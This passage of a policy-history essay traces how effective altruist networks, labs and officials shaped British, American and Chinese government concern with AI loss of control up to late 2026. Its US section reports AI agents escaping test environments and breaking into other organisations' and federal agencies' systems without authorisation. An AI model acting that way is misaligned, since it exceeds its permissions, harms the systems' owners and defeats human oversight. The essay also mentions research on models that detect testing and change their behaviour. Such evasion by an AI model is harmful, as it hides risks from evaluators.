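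The new institute completed the taskforce's change of purpose. It took over the safety research and testing, while the technology department kept the taskforce's original work of building British capabilities and finding uses for AI in public services. In the founding paper, the UK government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

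### Why the government acted, and why on this subject

The release of ChatGPT best explains why the British government decided to act on advanced AI. Ministers cited it when they funded the taskforce, and a year earlier a body devoted to foundation models would have made little sense to most politicians. But ChatGPT was available in many countries, and the British government first responded by trying to build and use such systems. The release alone cannot explain why Britain turned its attention to extreme risks between April and June.

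The heads of the laboratories better explain that change. They discussed existential threats with the prime minister before he announced the summit, and two of them publicly supported it in the announcement. Senior technology executives could also see Sunak without the communities' help. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that he met Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, in Darlington on 26 May, two days after the Downing Street meeting, and that they discussed growth in the industry. However, all three companies at the earlier meeting had links to the communities. OpenAI had taken money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn had been an early investor in DeepMind and one of its directors, and Amodei had been prominent in effective altruist work on AI before he founded Anthropic. Some of the three men's ideas about risk probably came from the communities, although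 their access to Downing Street by 2023 did not.

Sunak's interests help explain why he held a summit. Gill described him as in his element when talking about technology and enterprise, and suspected that he had "one eye on his legacy". Sunak ended the event by interviewing Elon Musk in public, which did little for policy but fits Gill's description. But he would have had similar reasons to hold a summit about growth or medical research, so his interests don't explain why the summit was about AI safety.

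Britain's position after leaving the European Union also made a summit attractive. In the June announcement, the government said Brexit allowed it to act "more quickly and agilely". ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Ada Derana's *UK to host world’s first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) linked the plan to Sunak's "uphill battle" to show that Britain still mattered.

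This ambition may also have influenced Sunak's choice of subject. The EU was already writing a detailed law on everyday uses of AI, while no country led on the safety of frontier models. The New Statesman described Sunak's strategy as regulating lightly to attract the European headquarters of AI companies while claiming world leadership on AI rules. Frontier risk suited both aims, because Britain could lead on it without imposing new duties on most businesses. Sunak could have chosen the subject for this reason even if the communities had never lobbied him, though someone would still have had to persuade him that it was serious.

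Security officials probably influenced what the institute tested. The government first announced the taskforce in a national security document and later put national security figures on its advisory board. In the institute's founding paper, the government argued that only governments could run some tests because they required very sensitive knowledge. That argument applies best to weapons and cyberattacks. Martin thought that exaggerating existential danger would draw effort away from present problems, as he believed predictions of a "Cyber 9/11" had done. If other security officials agreed with him, they are unlikely to have prompted the government's interest in loss of control.

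The evidence therefore differs between the three choices. Without the communities, Britain would probably still have funded a taskforce, since ChatGPT and the wish for growth were reason enough. Sunak might well have held some kind of summit too. The communities probably influenced the choice to focus on extreme risks, but their effect is hard to isolate because their arguments reached ministers partly through company heads, famous scientists and Hogarth. They clearly influenced staffing, though most of the appointments came too late to explain the earlier decisions. Overall, the evidence best fits the claim that the communities sped up and shaped a response that was coming anyway. They may have been necessary for the attention to loss of control in particular, but showing this would require evidence about where Sunak's worry came from before 24 May.

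### The institute after Sunak

Sunak lost power in July 2024. The new Labour government had promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, but TIME reported six months later that no such law had reached Parliament. The institute kept working under voluntary agreements and had by then tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, told TIME that under a voluntary system it was hard not to stay on good terms with the companies.

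In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The new name might suggest that ministers had lost interest in loss of control and now cared mainly about criminals and hostile states. The research programme does not bear this out. Loss of control was one of four testing priorities in 2023. The AI Security Institute now gives seven examples of its research areas, and three of them concern loss of control:

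- Alignment: whether AI systems reliably behave as people intend.
- Control: how people can oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned.
- Autonomy: whether systems can do AI research, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

The other four are cyberattacks, the safeguards against misuse, AI's influence on people, and society's resilience. Bias and discrimination, part of the 2023 plan, are not among the seven. The list only gives examples and does not show how the institute divides its money. The New York Times, describing the institute's work in May 2026, put cyberthreats, weapons and manipulation first. It also reported that researchers there were studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which would make it harder to detect a system likely to escape control.

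The institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The New York Times puts its government backing at £360 million, which is probably a total over several years, since it is about five and a half times the annual figure. The American institute was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual funding. Outside its senior leadership, the British institute pays up to £145,000, far less than some of its staff could earn at an AI company.

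Companies have continued to give the institute access. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But it still has no power to regulate and does not learn how companies train their models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

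By July 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister, the third to oversee the institute. That month his government set up another AI Taskforce, led by the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, to put AI "at the very centre of government" (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

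On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries must unite around the principle that people always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wanted the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027, the Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Loss of control, one of several risks in Sunak's programme, was now the main theme of a prime minister's appeal.

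Political attention has thus outlasted Sunak and a change of governing party. Many of the officials who worked on AI safety in the institute's early years have stayed or returned:

| Person | Early role | Role in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce and then the institute | Chair of the institute |
| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's AI adviser | Director of the institute |
| Jade Leung | The institute's chief technology officer | Vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to Burnham's AI Taskforce |
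| Ollie Ilott | Director of the institute | Head of Burnham's AI Taskforce |

Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported Ilott's new job in August. Leung had also advised Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, while working at the institute. Their careers suggest that decisions made in 2023 helped keep later prime ministers aware of loss of control, because they inherited officials already working on it.

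Those prime ministers also had new reasons to worry about AI. The institute found in 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. According to The Straits Times, Burnham also told the committee that hackers appeared to have used AI to help them attack the Department for Work and Pensions a week earlier. Such events might also have alarmed a government without an institute, but it would have known less about the models involved.

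The institute now warns ministers directly, as outside groups did before 2023. Its directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, the day before his appearance, and Downing Street published the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*) within minutes of its own announcement. The Straits Times reported that the institute said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham's office evidently planned to release the letter and the announcement together, so the timing does not show that the letter changed his mind.

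## The United States: funded advisers, a safety institute and the change of government in 2025

The communities were paying for policy advice in Washington well before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy financed a new security think tank from 2019 and, from 2022, specialists inside Congress and federal agencies. When American officials began writing rules for advanced AI in 2023, some of their advisers owed their jobs to this money. In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office with advisers who distrusted effective altruists. American policy since then is a rough test of how far official concern about AI depended on the communities' access to power.

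### Think tanks and Senate offices

Most of the money went to research organisations. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. The grants total $112.5 million, but they also paid for work on subjects far from loss of control, such as computer chips and China.

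Jason Matheny studied existential risk at Bostrom's Oxford institute, according to Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He was CSET's founding director, then oversaw policy on technology and national security in Joe Biden's White House before becoming head of RAND, where Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend both grants. Politico called him a "luminary" of effective altruism. No British official of similar rank is known to have had such close ties to the movement in 2023.

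Funders spent smaller sums on placing people in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits technology specialists and pays their salaries while they work for a government office or a think tank. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy effectively created the institute in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

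Both articles cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis, which lets a non-profit pay the salary of someone working temporarily for the government. The office gets a specialist for free and decides what work they do. The practice predates Horizon, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress also pay for fellows in Congress.

Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Current and former fellows worked at the departments of defence, homeland security and state, and at RAND and CSET. In the Senate, they worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading on AI for majority leader Chuck Schumer.

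| Office in October 2023 | Fellow's subject | What the office said |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Heinrich, Democrat | AI | Senior aides always supervised the fellow |
| Senator Rounds, Republican | AI | No reply |
| Senator Young, Republican | Biosecurity | The fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | AI; the fellow had come from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on the senator's licensing plan |
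| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow worked under policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on a law about chips and science, and then joined the staff |

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy wanted rules for advanced AI and had given money to OpenAI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that its funders or grantees wanted to make money from policy, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send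 fellows to particular offices.

An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates these replies. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Horizon could therefore have attracted applicants worried about these risks without testing anyone's beliefs. Some fellows were not worried, and the Washington Examiner found that several had published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

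A fellow's presence in a congressional office shows access, but to show influence, someone would have to identify a bill or clause that the office would not have wanted without the fellow. Open Philanthropy had said fellows would help draft legislation, and at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. The placements Politico documented were most concentrated in Congress, the branch of government that did least on AI. Congress passed very little AI legislation under Biden, and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the communities, describes "vanishingly little progress" at the federal level.

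They were also small compared with ordinary lobbying. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that five of the largest technology companies together spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That total covered all their lobbying, including on tax and privacy, but it was more than twenty times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for Horizon's first fellows. Zwetsloot argued that offices needed their own specialists to avoid being overpowered by companies' lobbyists.

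### A licensing plan in April 2023

The best-documented attempt at persuasion came from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico described as a well-known effective altruist. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He also wrote that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished.

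That September, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that included licences. The order of events fits the claim that the communities shaped Congress's options. However, nobody has shown that either senator's staff were among the 40, and licensing had a more famous advocate in OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had recommended it to a Senate committee in May, at a hearing that Blumenthal chaired. Anthropic, which had closer ties to the communities than OpenAI did, did not join Altman in recommending it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, objected in June that licensing "looks like picking winners". The framework did not become law.

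Alstott also testified to senators in September about existential risks, particularly from biological weapons. Mitt Romney, a Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His wording suggests that the testimony reinforced a fear he already had.

### The executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its most demanding section required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a very high threshold of computing power and to share their safety test results. The section applied to models that might pose serious dangers, and its definition gave three examples of such dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight". The order was therefore an official document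 that named loss of control, which meets the test for early attention.

The Washington Examiner gives the most specific evidence of the communities' part in the order. At an internal RAND meeting that month, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export limits and an important executive action that he expected the White House to take the following week. The remark is more credible than credit claimed afterwards, because he made it privately before the order came out and knew roughly when it would appear. But "informed" doesn't show how much RAND contributed, and heads of think tanks have reason to tell their staff that their work matters. Six months earlier, RAND had taken $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for research on AI risk, though it said that its rules prevented any funder from influencing its analysis.

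The communities also had links to people inside the White House. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, had come from CSET, a grantee. That does not make him an effective altruist, and his research had been on cybersecurity and international competition. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the order, had no known ties to the communities.

Much of the order came from elsewhere. The White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, told Politico that effective altruists' focus on catastrophe was "speculative science fiction". In May 2023 Biden and Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies then asked for a second meeting, about cybersecurity, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration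 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July the leading companies signed promises on "safety, security, and trust", which the administration published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

| Subject of the order | Evidence of the communities' part | Other likely origins |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on very large models and their safety tests | Matheny's remark about RAND's analyses; Buchanan's time at CSET | The companies' promises in July to test their models |
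| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Open Philanthropy paid for RAND's work on biosecurity | Security and health officials, after the pandemic |
| Cyber defence | None known | Security agencies, and the meeting the companies requested |
| Discrimination and civil rights | None known | The 2022 blueprint and civil rights groups |

The full text of the July promises listed the dangers for which companies would test, including a model's capacity to "self-replicate", or make copies of itself. The Alignment Research Center, the grantee that Paul Christiano had founded, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for this ability before the model's release in March 2023, when hardly anyone else was running such tests. The term is therefore better evidence of the communities' influence on the concern with control than words such as "alignment", which every laboratory was using by July. It probably reached the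 White House through the companies.

The order as a whole fits the claim that the communities sped up and shaped a response that was already coming. The White House was working on AI before ChatGPT's release, and afterwards would very likely have issued some order without RAND's help. The reporting rules and the mention of human control are the parts most likely to have been weaker or absent without it. Even so, the administration did not adopt the communities' priorities wholesale. In London on 1 November, Harris called existential threats "profound", but she also described people already harmed by faulty and discriminatory AI and said the danger could "feel existential" to them too. The AI Now Institute reads the speech as a deliberate counterpoint to Sunak's summit.

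### Paul Christiano and the American institute

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute during Harris's visit to London. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an old and respected agency that sets measurement standards. The safety institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic policy aide in the White House and had no known ties to the communities.

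Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. He had already worked with the British taskforce. Before that, he had led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback. He supported effective altruism and was known for estimating a much higher chance of an AI catastrophe than most researchers do.

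VentureBeat, a technology news site, had reported in March that some NIST employees objected to Christiano's expected appointment and some had threatened to resign. They feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, so the number of objectors is unknown. Their complaint did not concern his technical ability, which few people in the field would have questioned. The objections came from civil servants under a Democratic administration, when Republicans had shown little interest in the subject.

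The appointment came more than five months after the government announced the institute, so it cannot have been a reason for creating it, but it may have influenced what the institute tested. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing. The AI Now Institute argues that such arrangements let companies lead their own regulation, and that worry about existential risk brought government and industry closer together. The same objection applies to Britain's institute, which also depended on companies' goodwill.

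### Access withdrawn

Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered officials to find and revoke policies that acted as "barriers to American AI innovation". The following month his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley, that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

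In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". His examples were cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and did not include loss of control. But the administration kept the institute and had it continue testing models.

Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, judged that the administration's AI plan of July 2025 left safety behind. That fairly describes the plan's priorities, though the plan did recommend research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety, later told the Washington news site NOTUS that in this period the White House had "actually rejected" safety as a concern.

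The communities also came under attack. In April Senator Ted Cruz opened an investigation into an AI non-profit for possible misuse of public money. In November David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

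The poll does not show that effective altruist donors caused Americans' distrust of AI. China and the United States differ in many ways besides the amount that effective altruists spend there, and Sacks would have needed to show that American opinion changed when and where the money arrived. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about extinction, so the public's distrust is not the kind the donors would have tried to create. Open Philanthropy replied more mildly that AI had enormous potential and that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view of the risks.

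It is less clear how completely the communities lost access. Effective altruists had no obvious allies among Trump's AI advisers. But the Washington Examiner found that Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also recruited from it. Many fellows took permanent government jobs when their placements ended.

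Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced AI chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Many effective altruists favour limits on China's access to chips, but so do security hawks with no connection to Horizon. After 2024 the networks seem to have done best on subjects where they had such allies. The events of 2025 are therefore a test of how the networks fare when they lose the White House but keep some allies elsewhere.

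### The return of official concern in 2026

The administration's position began to change in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, the hacking model that it withheld from the public. On 5 May, according to the consultancy EY, CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers to examine their models before release. The White House was also drafting an executive order inspired partly by Mythos, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026).

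Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May with technology executives in the Oval Office, but cancelled the event. Newsday reported that he did not like the text and told reporters he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. A draft had asked companies for access to new models 90 days before release. After companies complained, the administration cut this to 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the final text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The leaked draft may already have contained the 30-day period, but even if it did not, that change would leave most of the text the same.

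Trump signed the order without ceremony on 2 June. It asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, whereas Biden had required companies to share information. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that agencies must develop benchmarks for models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) adds that the benchmarking is classified and that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and NIST are among the bodies responsible. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by criticising the constraints that "the prior administration" put on developers.

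The June order was about people using AI to attack computers. Cameron thought it would also help guard against rogue AI, but the order's policy statement in the Federal Register (2026) is about protecting information systems from "external threats". An administration can worry about hackers with powerful models and still think that the models will follow instructions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished a framework for the tests in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot easily check what the government tests for.

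Loss of control entered the administration's policy more clearly on 29 September. Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page accord, whose terms Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out. Companies that train frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
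- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor.
- A committee of the company's board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that managers fix problems.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord, as did the president of OpenAI. Trump called it morally binding, but it created no legal duties, and he told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies could still decide how far their own oversight should go.

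The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He applied the new term to all AI, including chatbots, so his use of the word that is also the title of Bostrom's book is not evidence that he had accepted Bostrom's argument.

In early October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, would also serve on it (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies. It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, so its report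 is due in early 2027. Its remit reportedly includes how companies should report incidents and how the government should respond (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). When it started work in mid-October, it told the laboratories to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

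### What changed the administration's mind

New capabilities best explain the timing of the June order. Models had been improving throughout 2025, but the administration had shown little alarm. Mythos was different because it could do something officials already feared from human attackers, and because its maker would not release it. The order's contents closely match that fear.

Incidents better explain the September accord. By then Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, and Nextgov, a site covering government technology, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from two federal agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website. Mascellino connects the accord's wording about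 unintended hacking to these disclosures. The June order, which came before most of the incidents, seems to have had no such wording. Officials had only thought experiments and laboratory tests to go on in 2023, but by late 2026 they could read about AI systems that had done things nobody had asked them to do on government computers.

Security agencies have run much of the response. The National Security Agency helps to design the tests, and the director of national intelligence leads the task force. It is less clear whether they pressed for action or were given the job. Their prominence partly supports a prediction Landau-Taylor made in January 2025, that if activists persuaded Washington that AI was all-important, the government would develop it for military purposes rather than halt it. In the June order, Trump promises to protect America's "global AI dominance" as well as its security.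 But as far as anyone has shown, he signed it in response to a hacking model, not because activists persuaded him.

There is little evidence that surviving networks drove the change. No published account credits a Horizon fellow, RAND or an effective altruist adviser with the June order or the accord. The networks may still have mattered indirectly. CAISI, which negotiated the May 2026 agreements, began as the institute that Biden's administration set up, and Anthropic's leaders came out of the communities' work on AI safety. Several of the escapes happened during companies' own tests, and the communities had helped establish the practice of testing models for dangerous behaviour. Without an institute like CAISI, and with companies that did not test or disclose, the government might have learned of the problem later and from a worse accident.

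In 2025 the British institute went on studying loss of control under a new government and a new name, while the American administration told its institute to focus on other work. Officials in both countries could see the same models improving, so technology alone cannot explain the difference. One reason may be that a team of specialists survived in London. Another may be the change of party in Washington, since Labour had campaigned on stricter rules for AI and Trump had promised to repeal Biden's.

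The Trump administration paid attention to loss of control in 2026, after a year of open hostility to the communities. This suggests that a government can take up the issue without being under their influence. It is weaker evidence about 2023, when there were no escapes to report and Mythos did not exist. Given the evidence officials had then, somebody had to argue for taking the danger seriously, and the communities did so most often.

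### Did the association make the concern partisan?

Sacks's attack shows how the communities' reliance on a few donors could be used against them. He could point to those donors, one of them in prison for fraud, and treat the worry about AI as something they had bought, without discussing whether an AI system might escape control. A concern with many unconnected sponsors would have been harder to dismiss this way. Open Philanthropy's funding of think tanks, fellows and campaign groups also gave Weiss-Blatt a network to map.

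Others had made this complaint before Republicans did. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that the network's members were "so homogenous in their ideology" that they could out-organise everyone else. Venkatasubramanian, who had helped to write the Biden administration's blueprint, compared their methods to those of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. NIST staff reportedly objected to Christiano. These critics thought the communities drew attention away from discrimination and corporate power. Sacks opposed the same movement, but he did not want to regulate discrimination or corporate power either.

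It probably had little to do with the repeal of Biden's order. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on the same day, on subjects from climate to immigration, and he objected to regulation of AI in general. Opposition to safety rules also did not follow party lines. In 2024 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the largest AI developers. Eight Democratic members of Congress had written that the bill could harm "the innovation economy of California". Romney, Hawley, Rounds and Young, all Republicans, took an interest in the dangers of AI.

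The events of 2026 suggest that an association with effective altruism matters less when the evidence is concrete. The warning about Mythos came from Anthropic, the leading laboratory with the closest ties to the movement, during a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The administration had strong political reasons to dismiss the warning as marketing or more propaganda from doomers. Instead, it asked to test the models, and four months later Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had both signed the accord.

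## China: official concern about loss of control with few effective altruists

The Chinese government has taken up loss of control even though China has very few effective altruists or rationalists. The country has strong AI laboratories and produces about an eighth of the world's articles on AI safety. Its president has said that AI must stay under human control, and officials have overseen three editions of a national framework that warns of AI escaping human control. Whether this refutes the claim that the two communities are necessary for a government to take up the issue depends on when the concern began and how much of it came through the communities' books, open letters and meetings.

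### A community kept small on purpose

Fewer than 3.5 per cent of respondents to the 2024 EA survey lived in China. That is at most 73 people in a country of 1.4 billion, or about 0.05 per million, one-eightieth of the British rate. Members in China may have been less willing to answer a foreign questionnaire, but even if they were a tenth as likely to respond as British members, membership per person would be about an eighth of Britain's.

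The movement's leaders had chosen not to recruit widely in China. In 2018, 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, published *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018), which observed that few effective altruists knew much about China. The organisation wanted some of them to become specialists on the country. The current version of the guide, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, argues against building a broad movement there, because the Chinese state is often wary of private groups that seek change from below and a blacklisting would be nearly impossible to reverse. It favours making "a small number of strong connections with experts in China". It also mentions a WeChat group of around 100 Chinese speakers, with local meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong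 and Taipei.

Language was another obstacle. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* (2018), Benjamin Todd warned that the first Chinese rendering of the movement's name implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology. One translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. Todd later became keener on expansion and praised a Chinese programme, the Tianxia Fellowship, but by then his warning had probably had some effect. A commenter on the EA Forum thread *Question about contacting EAs in China* said it had delayed most Chinese translations for many years.

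A fellowship at New York University's Shanghai campus ran into the difficulties 80,000 Hours had feared. A student founded it in September 2022 as an eight-week course in effective altruist ideas, and didn't use the movement's name in advertising. Nine of the twelve participants in its final semester attended every meeting. About four made a trial or full pledge to give away part of their income, but only one was strongly considering a career in AI safety. The committee that approves student clubs worried about foreign influence because the group had ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. Organisers also kept leaving to study at other campuses, and the founder paused the group indefinitely after two semesters.

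*AI Safety in China*, a 2023 LessWrong post by a Chinese writer, described the field as "almost nonexistent" in the country. The writer guessed that 10 to 20 people had jobs in it, mostly expatriates and mostly effective altruists, and that fewer than ten did technical alignment work. The writer called effective altruism "a toxic brand in China" and so advised people who cared about AI safety to dissociate themselves from the movement and pay respected researchers well.

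The post may have described the communities in China fairly, but it understated Chinese concern about AI. Prominent computer scientists there had been writing about catastrophic risk for at least two years, and a commenter pointed out that several well-known Chinese figures had just signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. The writer was looking for people in the kind of AI safety jobs that Western donors fund, and so missed professors and government advisers who had taken up the subject on top of their ordinary work. The post was more perceptive about politics. The writer thought that Beijing made decisions on the advice of experts, and that AI safety seemed less weird to Chinese elites than to Western ones.

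### From scientists to Xi

Chinese technical experts were discussing catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). This study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable.

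Gao Wen, who directed a major AI laboratory, and Huang Tiejun, who led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, made a more explicit argument in 2021. They and several co-authors wrote that a system able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion" and that, without enough countermeasures, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, considers the paper important mainly because of Gao's influence. Gao sat on several government advisory bodies and was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders.

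In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms for AI, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the committee. The British government took "non-aligned" AGI seriously in its AI strategy the same month. The Chinese norms were advisory and the British passage had no budget. But the British passage is clearer evidence of worry about loss of control, because Chinese leaders had long said that AI should be "controllable", and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant that the state should control it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a call for *anquan* may concern runaway machines, hackers or forbidden political content.

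China's binding rules at the time dealt mainly with content. Between 2021 and 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Companies had to carry out "safety/security evaluations", but the main purpose was to stop politically sensitive material from spreading.

ChatGPT made the scientists' warnings more frequent and prominent. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on the safety of frontier AI with Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, had mentioned the subject in talks since about 2020 and now did so much more often. In October he and Xue co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of human extinction. Yao later told a Shanghai conference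 that people had learned how to make a "new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that it would eliminate them if they did nothing.

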